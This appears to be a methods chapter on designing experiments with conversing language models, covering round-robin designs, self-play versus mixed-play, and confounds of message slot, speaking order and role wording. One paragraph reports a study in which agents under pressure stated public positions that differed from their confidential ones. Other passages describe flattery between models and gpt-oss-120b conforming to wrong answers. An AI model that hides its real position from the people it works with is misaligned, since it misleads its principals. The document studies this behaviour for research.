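With two models, the correction divides by zero. Three models give six averages, one for each pairing of speaker and partner, in each role. Estimating the mean, actor effects and partner effects uses up five, leaving only one for detecting relationship effects. Four models leave five and six models leave 19, so four is a sensible minimum. Psychologists typically use many groups of four to six people, according to *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026).

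Each pair also needs more than one session because, as Nestler and colleagues explain, researchers cannot distinguish a relationship effect from error with a single score per pair. Sessions are easy to repeat with language models, but detecting small effects requires many of them. If each session gives one yes-or-no score and the rate is about 30 per cent, the standard error for each pair is 4.6 percentage points with 100 sessions and 1.4 with 1,000.

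Using few partners also makes models look more different than they are, because each model's average includes its relationship effects with those particular partners. In Kenny's example, correcting for this removes about a quarter of the apparent variance between actors. Kenny treats the participants as a random sample from a population, but seven chatbots chosen for their price or popularity are not a random sample. An experimenter can therefore usually describe those seven more reliably than estimate how much chatbots vary in general.

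The basic model treats all speakers as interchangeable. Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Dyadic IRT Model* that this assumption fails for pairs with fixed roles, such as supervisor and trainee. For a critic and a proposer, the experimenter has to run each pair with the roles assigned both ways and add a term for the effect of the role.

A full round-robin grows quickly, from 6 pairs with four models to 45 with ten. A *block design* needs fewer conversations because each model in one group talks only to the models in a second group. The second group can serve as a fixed panel of partners, so adding a model to the study takes only a few more conversations. All the models under study then face the same partners, though their ranking might change with a different panel.

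### Self-play and mixed-play

A chatbot can also talk to a copy of itself, which no person can do. Researchers call this *self-play*, and call a conversation between two different models *mixed-play*. Self-play fills the cells that a round-robin of people leaves empty. In the terms of the social relations model, a model's average score in self-play is:

μ + a(i) + p(i) + r(i,i)

Self-play therefore combines how a model behaves with how it makes its partners behave. A model that rarely hedges but makes its partners hedge more could appear to hedge an average amount.

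In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) had two agents debate a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, and asked each for a public and a confidential position. When past events gave one agent something to lose by disagreeing openly, its two positions differed in 9 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 92 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both agents were always the same model, so Gemini's higher figure may mean that the agent under pressure gave way easily or that its opponent argued more forcefully. Giving every model the same opponent would separate these explanations.

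### Ko and Geiping's debates

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) used self-play as a baseline and mixed-play as the test. Two agents debated one of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. System prompts gave one agent the case for the proposal and the other the case against, and told each agent that it believed its case. Both agents received the same neutral opening message. The study paired six models in every possible combination and a seventh, GPT-4.1 nano, only with GPT-4o mini.

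The researchers used software that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. They treated each list as a point and used the distance between two points to measure how much the messages differ. They subtracted the average for each topic from the messages on that topic, so that a debate about zoos would not look different just because it mentioned animals. They took a model's last message as its *endpoint*.

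Call A's endpoint in self-play s(A), and its endpoint when talking to B m(A|B). Three measures compare them, always within one topic:

**Partnerward pull** is how far A moved from its self-play endpoint towards B's, as a fraction of the distance between the two endpoints. At 0, A has not moved in B's direction, and at 1 it has moved the whole way.

pull(A|B) = [m(A|B) − s(A)] · [s(B) − s(A)] / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖²

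**Pair contraction** is how much closer the two models end up in mixed-play than in self-play.

contraction(A,B) = 1 − ‖m(A|B) − m(B|A)‖ / ‖s(A) − s(B)‖

**Off-axis drift** is how far A moved in directions that lead neither towards B's self-play endpoint nor away from it.

drift(A|B) = ‖[m(A|B) − s(A)] − pull(A|B) × [s(B) − s(A)]‖ / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖

For example, suppose that on a two-dimensional map, A's self-play endpoint is (0, 0) and B's is (10, 0). In mixed-play, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 4). A's pull is then 0.3, B's is 0.2, and each has an off-axis drift of 0.4. The models end up 5 units apart instead of 10, a contraction of 50 per cent.

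### Do the models have regions of their own?

Ko and Geiping first claim that each model's self-play debates end in a characteristic region, which they call an attractor-like basin. Their basin separation score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which they interpret as separation.

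But the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so dividing by the first spread gives 1 plus a non-negative number. Two identical models would score about 2.

A better test is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of 0.066, which is higher than chance would produce but low enough to show that the regions overlap heavily. Final messages in self-play therefore differ somewhat by model, but it would often be hard to tell which model wrote a single message.

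### Who moved whom

Mixed-play brought models closer together by 23.6 per cent on average. The figure ranged from 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 per cent for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. If the researchers had first averaged each model's endpoints over all topics, instead of matching them by topic, they would have reported a contraction of 44.0 per cent.

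Some of the contraction may come from sharing a conversation. Two self-play debates about school uniforms can drift to different subjects by turn 20, while two speakers in the same debate are still answering each other. This is an effect of the partner, but it doesn't mean one model has adopted the other's manner.

The pull differed considerably between models:

| Model | Average pull | Partners | Spread of self-play endpoints |
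|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 5 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 1 | 0.38 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners moved about 63% of the way towards it. Four of its five partners clearly moved towards it more than it moved towards them. The difference with the fifth, Qwen 3.5, was too small to distinguish from zero.

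Ko and Geiping describe GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable, but they base this on a single partner, GPT-4o mini. The 0.665 could come from GPT-4.1 nano itself, from GPT-4o mini's influence, or from something particular to that pair. A round-robin is meant to separate these explanations.

The pull also has a weakness that affects every row. It would be above zero even if partners had no influence at all. Suppose that A's self-play endpoint happens to land far from where A usually finishes. The line from that stray point to B's endpoint then tends to lead partly back towards A's usual region, and a second run of A will probably land there too. The formula counts this return as pull towards B. If V(A) and V(B) are the variances of the two models' endpoints from run to run, and D is the distance between their usual endpoints, the pull expected from chance alone is roughly:

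V(A) / [D² + V(A) + V(B)]

If both variances equal D², that is one third. To find the real figure, an experimenter could replace the mixed-play run in the formula with a second self-play run. Ko and Geiping made this kind of comparison only for off-axis drift, using self-play endpoints from other topics. The average drift was 0.817 in mixed-play and 0.752 in the comparison, so most of the mixed-play drift reflects ordinary variation.

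The ranking of the models is safer than the size of the pull. A more variable model will seem more malleable, and the two models at the bottom of the table do have the widest spreads. However, Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 have almost the same spread, and Grok's pull is nearly twice as large. Gemini Flash has the narrowest spread and still moved more than halfway. (These spreads are across topics, so they are only a rough guide to variation between runs.)

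### Meta-commentary and flattery

Ko and Geiping had an LLM judge score every message for conversational traits, because distances don't show what the models picked up from each other. They measured a model's influence on a partner by subtracting the partner's score in self-play from its score when talking to that model.

In self-play, about a third of Claude Haiku's argumentative moves were meta-commentary, or remarks about the conversation itself, compared with 12 per cent for the next-highest model. Meta-commentary made up an average of about 9 per cent of its five partners' moves when they talked to their own copies, and 24 per cent when they talked to Haiku. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash-Lite took up the same theme.

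How much a model flattered depended partly on its conversation partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini Flash-Lite raised its partners' flattery by 0.12, Qwen 3.5 by 0.10 and GPT-4o mini by 0.08, while Haiku lowered it by 0.04. Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini ended a debate about school uniforms by repeatedly thanking and praising each other.

These results are easier to interpret than the distances because they involve a specific behaviour that increases in a different model. The self-play baseline also helps rule out a general drift towards agreement. Across all the debates, the agreement score rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing ones. A comparison with the start of the debate would have mistakenly counted this shared tendency as the partner's influence, whereas a comparison with a self-play debate of the same length accounts for it.

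After each turn, the agents rated their agreement with statements about the topic. In mixed-play, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral, whether they had started by agreeing or disagreeing. Grok kept an extreme position even as its messages came to resemble its partner's, so opinions did not simply follow style.

### Is self-play a model's intrinsic behaviour?

Ko and Geiping describe self-play as a baseline for a model's intrinsic conversational behaviour. But the partner in self-play is a copy of the model and has the same tendencies, so each can amplify what the other does.

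Suppose that a model's rate of flattery in each message is a small base rate plus 80 per cent of the rate in its partner's last message. Model A's base rate is 5 per cent and B's is 8 per cent. The long-run rates are:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner that never flatters | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Self-play | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Mixed-play (A with B) | 31.7% | 33.3% | 1.7 points |

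Self-play makes the difference between the models five times as large, and mixed-play nearly hides it. Neither model is stronger or more malleable than the other, but they converge in mixed-play because each echoes its partner.

The debates are consistent with this. In the first three turns of self-play, six models had almost the same flattery scores, between 0.34 and 0.40. By the last three turns, the scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Haiku's meta-commentary rose from 7 to 48 per cent over the same period. In a more extreme case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that free conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 nearly always moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to near-wordless symbols. Ko and Geiping cite the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

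Alternatively, the opening message and assigned positions may constrain the early turns, so that a model's own manner takes time to appear. Ko and Geiping found similar regions when they repeated some debates and when they gave both copies a neutral role, which makes chance and the debate roles less likely causes, but neither check changed the partner. The pull is more informative about the partner's effect. Claude Haiku stayed fairly close to its self-play endpoint with other partners, so self-play seems a reasonable guide to how it behaves in general. Nemotron moved more than halfway towards its partners, so self-play is a poor guide to how it behaves in general.

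### Four versions of one model

The experiment on post-training recipes by Zhang and colleagues allows a more direct check, because it includes every pairing of four models and also their self-pairings. The four are the Meta, DeepSeek and Tülu-3-DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B and a fourth, Tülu-3-RLVR, from the same project as Tülu-3-DPO. DeepSeek's version writes out its reasoning before answering. Each of the 16 combinations replied in turn to 100,000 forum posts. The researchers then checked the last paragraph of the second reply for phrases such as "perhaps" or "I think". The percentages of second replies containing such a hedge were:

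| First to reply | Meta's version second | Tülu-3-DPO second | Tülu-3-RLVR second | DeepSeek's version second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu-3-DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu-3-RLVR | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek's version | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

If self-play simply showed a model's general behaviour, its twelve mixed pairings should predict it. Estimating the actor and partner effects from those twelve cells, with the correction given earlier, and adding them to the mean gives these predictions:

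| | Predicted in self-play | Observed in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 42% | 40% |
| Tülu-3-DPO | 21% | 21% |
| Tülu-3-RLVR | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek's version | 16% | 34% |

The prediction is nearly exact for three models, but DeepSeek's version hedged about twice as often with its copy as its behaviour with others would suggest. It hedged less than both Tülu versions with every partner they shared but more than either in self-play, so a researcher who had seen only self-play would have ranked them wrongly. A single reply was enough to produce the excess, so amplification over many turns can't explain it. It may be related to the distinctive format of the reasoning text.

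The paper's main result is that DeepSeek's version changed its hedging rate by 18.2 points depending on which version replied first. That figure is the gap between its self-play and its replies to a Tülu model. Among its other partners, the rate varied only from 16 to 20 per cent. This is strong evidence that self-play can be unusual, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's version generally responds to who its partner is.

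### A reversal in the repair figures

Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for the correcting phrases, which they call "repair". With no role assigned, the largest contrast among the four versions was +8.43 points. When they gave every second speaker the role of a "thoughtful skeptic", it was −8.64. They attribute the change of sign to the role.

The two figures don't seem to compare the same models. The paper says that −8.64 is the difference between Meta's version replying to DeepSeek's and Meta's version replying to Tülu-3-RLVR. It doesn't name the pair behind +8.43. In the published rates, only one contrast that changes a single speaker is large enough, the difference between Tülu-3-RLVR replying to itself and to DeepSeek's version. If that identification is right, the subtractions also run in opposite directions. Putting them in the same order gives:

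| Second speaker | Role | After DeepSeek's version | After Tülu-3-RLVR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-RLVR | none | 5% | 14% | −8.4 points |
| Meta's version | none | 7% | 11% | about −4 points |
| Meta's version | sceptic | not given | not given | −8.6 points |

Repair phrases are rarer after DeepSeek's version in every row. The sceptic role seems to have roughly doubled the difference for Meta's version without reversing it. Even this result is tentative because the phrase count barely agreed with an LLM judge.

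To show a real reversal, an experimenter would have to measure the same second speaker with the same two partners under both roles. If the sign changed, DeepSeek's version would have no general tendency to encourage or discourage repair, and we would have to specify the role when describing its influence. This would still provide little evidence about whether the second speaker has its own trait, because these contrasts change only the first speaker.

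A separate test of hedging in models from different developers gives better evidence that a role can overturn a ranking. In this test, the phrase count agreed well with the judge. Without a role, Meta's Llama hedged in 28 per cent of first replies and Alibaba's Qwen in 18 per cent. The sceptic role lowered hedging by 15 to 17 points in Llama and raised it by 13 to 14 in Qwen. Shifts of that size could easily put Qwen ahead, in which case "Llama hedges more than Qwen" would describe the models' default behaviour rather than a model-specific trait.

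### What counts as "the model"

The four versions share a base model, but when replying to either Tülu version, Meta's version hedged 18 or 19 points more often than DeepSeek's. An actor effect attributed to "Llama" could therefore hold for one version and not another. Versions don't always differ, though, as the two Tülu versions hedged at almost identical rates.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than model family, by which they mean the developer's label. The evidence depends on whether hedging is counted across the whole reply or only in its last paragraph. In first replies, versions of the same family differed by up to 76.5 points on the whole-reply count and by up to 19.5 on the last-paragraph count. Models from different families differed by up to 23.4. Much of the 76.5-point difference probably comes from written-out reasoning. In second replies, DeepSeek's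 version hedged in 93 per cent of whole replies, the highest rate of the four, but in only 22 per cent of last paragraphs, the lowest.

DeepSeek's unusual version of Llama also accounts for most of the diversity that the researchers found within the Llama family. They scored panels of three models by how much the models differed in their use of hedging, repair and challenge phrases, with 0 meaning identical use. A panel of models from three different families scored 0.034. A panel of Meta's version, Tülu-3-DPO and DeepSeek's version scored 0.251, but replacing DeepSeek's version with Tülu-3-RLVR lowered the score to 0.005.

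Settings can change a model's behavior even when its parameters stay the same. When extended thinking was turned on in Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate of phrases that dispute the previous message changed by up to 5.9 points, although this phrase count is unreliable. The safest unit of comparison is an exact model version together with its settings.

To tell whether a behaviour comes from the base model or the post-training, researchers would have to apply the same post-training recipes to several base models. Zhang and colleagues took a first step by testing a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that DeepSeek had trained in a similar way to its Llama model. The Qwen model hedged in 19 to 20 per cent of its replies, whether it was talking to a copy of itself or to Alibaba's version. It did not show the jump in hedging that DeepSeek's Llama showed in self-play, which suggests that the jump depends on the combination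 of base model and recipe. The comparison is weak because the hedging count agreed poorly with the judge on the Qwen models (a kappa of 0.14).

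## Separating the role from the message slot, the speaking order and the wording

Role rotation and round-robins treat "critic" as a single setting, but making model A the critic usually changes several things at once. A speaks second, and its instruction may sit in the system slot while the proposer's sits in the opening user message. The instruction may contain words such as "harsh" or "sceptic", which name the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. If A then objects more, the cause may be the job of criticising, the slot, the speaking order or the wording.

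The experimenter can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. To test the slot, the experimenter sends the same instruction, word for word, as a system message in half the sessions and as a user message in the rest. To test speaking order, the experimenter changes who speaks first, as in counterbalancing, and keeps the instructions the same. To test wording, the experimenter describes the same job in several ways. Two slots, two orders and three wordings give 12 versions of each role. If A objects more than B in all 12, that is much better evidence about the models than any number of sessions with one version.

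### One text in three slots

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, varied only the message slot. They placed each of 150 short texts in a conversation as an assistant message, a user message or a system message. The model being tested hadn't necessarily written the text, so only the chat format identified an assistant message as the model's own. The study covered 25 open-weight models.

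When asked who had written the text, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the text was in the assistant slot and at most 0.07 if it was elsewhere. Seven of the 25 models made this distinction. Another six represented text in the assistant slot differently internally but didn't identify it as their own when asked. The remaining 12 did neither.

The slot can also determine which role a model takes. In a number-guessing game, a message said that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if this message was in the assistant slot and make a guess if it was in the user slot. Four of the six models told the two cases apart without being asked who had written the message.

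An experimenter who pastes the transcript of two chatbots into one user message keeps every word but loses the message slots that marked which messages were the model's own. Some models may then respond differently, and a comparison with the live conversation would mix the effect of the slot with whatever the experimenter meant to test.

### Order, slot and label in conflicting instructions

A system prompt normally comes first, sits in the system slot and reads like a policy, so any of these may explain why a model follows or ignores it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Position, Role or Label?*, where "role" means the slot. They used 1,080 short tasks, each with up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name. Software checked which instruction each reply had followed,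 so the results don't depend on an LLM judge. They tested 14 open-weight models, with written-out reasoning both on and off where the model supported both, which gave 26 combinations of model and mode and 1,887,356 scored replies.

One of their experiments is a small crossed design. It sets a line labelled as the operator's policy against a competing line from the user, a tool or a saved note. The policy goes either in the system slot or in a user message, and either before or after its competitor. Its words and label are the same in all four layouts. For two of the larger models, both with reasoning on, the policy prevailed in these percentages of the replies that followed one of the two lines:

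| | Policy first | Policy last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, system slot | 22% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B, user slot | 27% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, developer slot | 75% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b, user slot | 68% | 54% |

The developer message in gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, serves here as the system message. For Qwen3-14B, order made a difference of about 40 points and the slot at most 5. For gpt-oss-120b, the developer slot added 7 points when the policy came first and 33 when it came last. Moving the policy to the end helped in the developer slot and hurt in the user slot, so the effects of order and slot depend on each other for this model.

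Other models in the two families differ in the same way. In conflicts between lines from the user, a tool and a saved note, tested in both orders, the Qwen 3 models followed the later line 69 to 89 per cent of the time and the two gpt-oss models 51 to 58 per cent. When a policy in the system slot opened the conversation, the Qwen 3 models followed it in 6 to 17 per cent of its conflicts, and the gpt-oss models in 63 and 76 per cent. These last two figures exclude replies in which gpt-oss took no action, often because it asked a question instead. Counting those replies as failures to follow the policy lowers the figures to 35 and 51 per cent, still well above Qwen 3.

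OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages, which would explain the pattern. But the families also differ in chat format and the software that ran them, and Laddha and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one of these.

In their most surprising result, when the task was to call a tool or write a file, an opening policy did worse in the system slot than in a user message, in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slot, because moving the policy also changes its distance from the descriptions of the available tools, which all three chat formats write into the system or developer turn. Formatting tasks, which offered no task tools, showed no such drop. But tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because tasks about the order of steps also offered tools, and in a group that combined these with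 tasks about refusing an action, the developer slot helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points.

The experiment tests the label less than the slot or the order, because the label stays the same in all four layouts. It measures what slot and order add to the label, but not how much the label's wording contributes. Measuring that would require sending the same line under several labels, and each source had only one.

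Putting two instructions in the same message also affects which one a model follows. When the user's line and the saved note were in the same message, the model followed whichever came first 72 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 23 to 63 per cent when they were in separate messages. Moving part of a critic's instruction from the system prompt into a separate message may therefore change which part the model follows.

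The study measures which of two short instructions prevails in a brief task. Its percentages don't measure how critical or flattering a model is in conversation, but its method can be applied there. Suppose a researcher gives the critic's instruction once, in an opening system message, and finds that a Qwen 3 model soon agrees with a friendly proposer while gpt-oss keeps objecting. Qwen may be more agreeable, or it may give more weight to recent text. Repeating the sessions with the instruction in a user message, and again with the instruction after the proposal, would help distinguish these explanations. Not every model allows all these versions, since the format of the newer Qwen 3.5 rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

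### Who speaks first

The first speaker in a conversation commits to something before reading anyone else, and every later message responds to what came before. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured the combined effect of these differences in *When Order Matters*. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. The stronger model spoke either before or after both weaker ones, while the models, questions and rules stayed the same. The experiment covered ten pairings of models and 798 questions.

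To measure influence, the researchers also had each model answer alone. They then looked only at questions where the two sides started with different answers and the debate ended on one of them. The stronger model's answer prevailed substantially more often when that model spoke first. A fixed speaking order would therefore have biased the estimate of its persuasiveness, upward if it always spoke first and downward if it always spoke last.

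The effect of speaking order can also look like a difference in temperament. When the stronger model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence. A model that seems too accommodating in a fixed speaking order may therefore seem that way partly because of its position.

If the same model always speaks first, researchers may also mistake an effect of speaking order for a lack of discretion. In *CalBench* (2026), a test in which language models schedule meetings, the first speaker often proposes times before seeing how much the others will reveal. The analysis compared each agent's meetings as first speaker with its other meetings in the same game. Averaged over all models, the score for excess disclosure of private information was about a quarter higher for first speakers (4.71) than for later ones (3.78). Overall, speaking first affected privacy much more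 than it affected the quality of the schedule.

How long an order effect lasts seems to depend on the task. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent, run in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, attitudes early in the debate leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first, but the difference had largely gone by the concluding remarks. In the debates of Xu and colleagues, the advantage of speaking first lasted until the final vote.

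In the political study's main debates, the neutral agent always spoke first, the Republican second and the Democrat third. This prevents a partisan from setting the tone, but it again ties each role to one place in the speaking order. Given what the six orders showed, comparisons of the agents' closing attitudes are probably safe, but comparisons of their opening attitudes are not.

### Customers who talk like sellers

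A prompt can assign a role that requires behavior unlike what the model learned in training. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had language models play customers and sellers negotiating over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Some customers began to talk like sellers. After one booking, the customer told the hotel's agent, "We look forward to welcoming you". The researchers call it *echoing* when an agent drops its assigned identity and takes on its partner's.

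The study paired 22 customer models (counting different reasoning settings separately) with three sellers and analysed more than 2,500 conversations. Echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations in every market, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o ranged from 17 per cent in industrial supplies to 58 per cent in car sales. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often on average than those that didn't (32.8 against 37.7 per cent). When echoing occurred, it began on average between the seventh and eighth turns.

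These rates depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o scored them and agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of a sample of 150. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28 per cent of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46 per cent.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether a vague prompt caused the echoing by writing the customer's role in three ways. The shortest version only named the role. The second added that the customer was looking for the best value within its constraints. The third stated that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations across the three versions, and OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

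This is good evidence that a few extra sentences don't eliminate echoing in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the three versions share some questionable wording. In the hotel prompts, all three call the model a "customer agent", which is close to the usual term for someone who serves customers. They also offer the buyer a "commission", which sellers usually earn. A version that said "you are a guest and want a room" would have tested the wording more thoroughly.

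The researchers attribute echoing to how developers train chat models. Training prepares models to serve a human, for example as assistants or booking agents. Models playing customers have to take the human's usual role, and they slip back into the service role they were trained for. In support of this, customers echoed more often than sellers in all three markets.

The study can't establish that the customer role caused this gap between customers and sellers, because different sets of models played the two roles. The customers were 22 models of very different quality. The sellers were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers chose partly because they echoed little. The team that always made A the critic had the same problem. Because the sellers were nearly fixed, it is fair to compare the customer models with each other, but only as customers facing those three partners.

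Shekkizhar and colleagues made 250,000 model calls and estimate that pairing all 22 models with one another would have taken about two million. A much smaller set of pairings, with each model playing both roles, would test their explanation. The three sellers also seem to be among the 22 customers, so the existing data should already contain all nine pairings of those three. Comparing how often each one echoed as a customer and as a seller would hold the model constant.

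A fourth setting, a medical consultation, complicates the explanation. Patients are also the ones being served, so models playing patients should slip into the doctor's part. But echoing appeared only in GPT-5 (2 per cent), the Gemini models (15 to 18 per cent) and Llama 3.1 8B (30 per cent). The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles apart. Yet Llama 3.1 8B echoed more often as a patient than as a customer in the sales conversations, where its rate was 11.5 per cent. Training to serve may well contribute to echoing, but it doesn't predict in which of these roles a model will echo more.

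### Measuring assistant habits in a simulated user

Developers often test chatbots with language models that play human users, but these simulated users tend to be too patient and cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, balanced across 24 topics, and had their main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, write two reflections on each, one as if it had been the user and one as if it had been the assistant.

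Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the topic should largely cancel when one subtracts one set of activations from the other. The average of these differences is the *role vector*:

v = average over conversations of [h(user reflection) − h(assistant reflection)]

Here h stands for the activations at the first word of a reflection. The researchers averaged over three wordings of the instruction so that v wouldn't depend on a single wording. The model wrote both reflections as ordinary replies, so the role changed but the message slot didn't, the reverse of Li and colleagues' design.

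To test whether v affects behaviour, Jeong and colleagues added it to the model's activations while the model wrote requests to a chatbot. An LLM judge scored the requests from 1 to 5 for how much they resembled a real user's. Adding v raised the average score from 1.5 to 3.8, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.1. The model had no instruction to act as a user in this test, so the 1.5 reflects its default behaviour rather than a failed attempt at the role.

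A simulation of maths tutoring gives a better idea of how large the assistant habits are when the model does have a role. Its instructions were to play a confused student. The table shows the percentage of messages with each behaviour, for real students and for the model without the vector and with the largest amount of it:

| | Real students | Model as student | With role vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
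| Expresses doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstands | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| Makes a mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Asks for clarification | 37% | 75% | 73% |

Without the vector, the model asked for clarification twice as often as real students and misunderstood about a sixth as often. Adding the vector brought the rate of misunderstandings close to that of real students, but the model then expressed far too much doubt and made too many mistakes, and it still asked for clarification too often. The assistant habits are therefore not a single quantity that one can subtract from a model's behaviour.

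The wording of the role made a larger difference than the vector. On a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real students' conversations, the vector raised the score from 2.61 to 2.73. A prompt that made the model reason first and gave it the particular student's profile and message length raised it to 3.50. This comparison isn't quite even, because the fuller prompt contains facts about the student the model is imitating.

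Jeong and colleagues also measured how far the activations pointed in the user's direction without adding anything to them. Across 3,150 simulated conversations, this measure had a correlation of 0.43 with similarity to real students, or 0.31 after allowing for message length, so it accounts for about a tenth to a fifth of the variation in similarity. The conversations came from seven kinds of prompt, and differences between the prompts may explain part of the correlation.

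Most of these results come from one fairly small model and rely on LLM judges. They support the view that a model playing a user retains measurable assistant habits, but they don't show that training the model to serve users caused those habits. Testing that would require the same measurements before and after post-training.

### Naming the experiment

A prompt can also reveal what the experimenter is looking for. Language models' training data includes descriptions of many famous experiments and their results, so a model that recognises one may produce the expected behaviour. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with a crossed design. The system prompt names the experiment in the *named* condition and presents the same task as routine in the *blind* condition. Each condition is run with both the textbook material and invented material that has the same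 structure but is unlikely to be in the training data.

The clearest result comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. About a third of human participants go along with the group. Bose wrote the other participants' answers in advance and recorded how often each model followed them, with 120 trials per condition:

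| | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, textbook lines | 0% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b, invented symbols | 0% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, textbook lines | 0% | less than 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, invented symbols | 0% | 0% |

A smaller Llama model's rate of conforming also stayed at or near zero throughout. None of the models gave in without the name, but a researcher who ran only the named version would have reported that gpt-oss-120b gives in to social pressure and Llama doesn't. When gpt-oss-120b conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it had probably not misjudged the lines.

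The effect of the name has at least two explanations. The model may recognise the experiment and act as its participants are known to act. Or it may treat the name as an instruction, since "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity". With the invented symbols, conformity fell by about half but didn't disappear. The model was therefore not merely repeating what it had read about lines, but this result is consistent with both explanations.

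Bose proposes two further tests. The first gives the task a false name, for example by calling the line task a study of anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate). If conformity disappeared, the behaviour would depend on the name and not on the task. The second omits the name but includes hints that make the experiment recognisable. Conformity would then suggest that the model had recognised the experiment, because the prompt would not name it.

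The effect of naming varies with the task and its content, so one can't correct for it by subtracting a constant amount. On gpt-oss-120b, naming made almost no difference to anchoring. In a test of framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes appear as gains or losses, it widened the gap between the two versions from 2 to 62 percentage points. When the model had to divide points between two groups, naming raised the refusal rate from 14 to 24 per cent with the textbook groups and lowered it from 19 to 10 per cent with invented ones.

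Role instructions can have the same weakness. In the experiment on post-training recipes, some of the change Zhang and colleagues found with the "thoughtful skeptic" role may come from the word "skeptic" rather than the task of replying critically. A blind version would ask the model to check the previous reply and answer its author, without naming an attitude. If two models differ under the named version but not the blind one, the difference may come from how they respond to the word "skeptic".

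## Control conditions with no assigned role

A control condition with no assigned role shows how a model behaves without a role, which role rotation can't do because it only compares assigned roles with each other. Suppose rotation shows that model A hedges in 20 per cent of its turns as proposer and 50 per cent as critic. These figures don't show which instruction changed the model's behaviour. If it also hedges in 20 per cent of its turns with no role, the critic's instruction adds 30 points and the proposer's has no effect, whereas a no-role rate of 50 per cent would mean that the proposer's instruction removes 30 points and the critic's has no effect.

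An *unspecified-role control* distinguishes these cases. It is identical to the other conditions except that the experimenter assigns no role, so it provides a baseline for measuring each role's effect on the model's behaviour. It can also reveal a change that every role produces, such as the shorter answers in the audit of support for caregivers, which a comparison among the four roles would have missed.

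### Four kinds of control

Experimenters have left the role unspecified in at least four ways, which hold different things constant:

| Control | What it shares with the role condition | What a difference may come from |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Task, topic and partner | Anything in the instruction, including its length |
| Generic label, such as "discussant" | The above, plus a system prompt | The particular task or stance |
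| Role title without duties | The above, plus the title | The list of duties |
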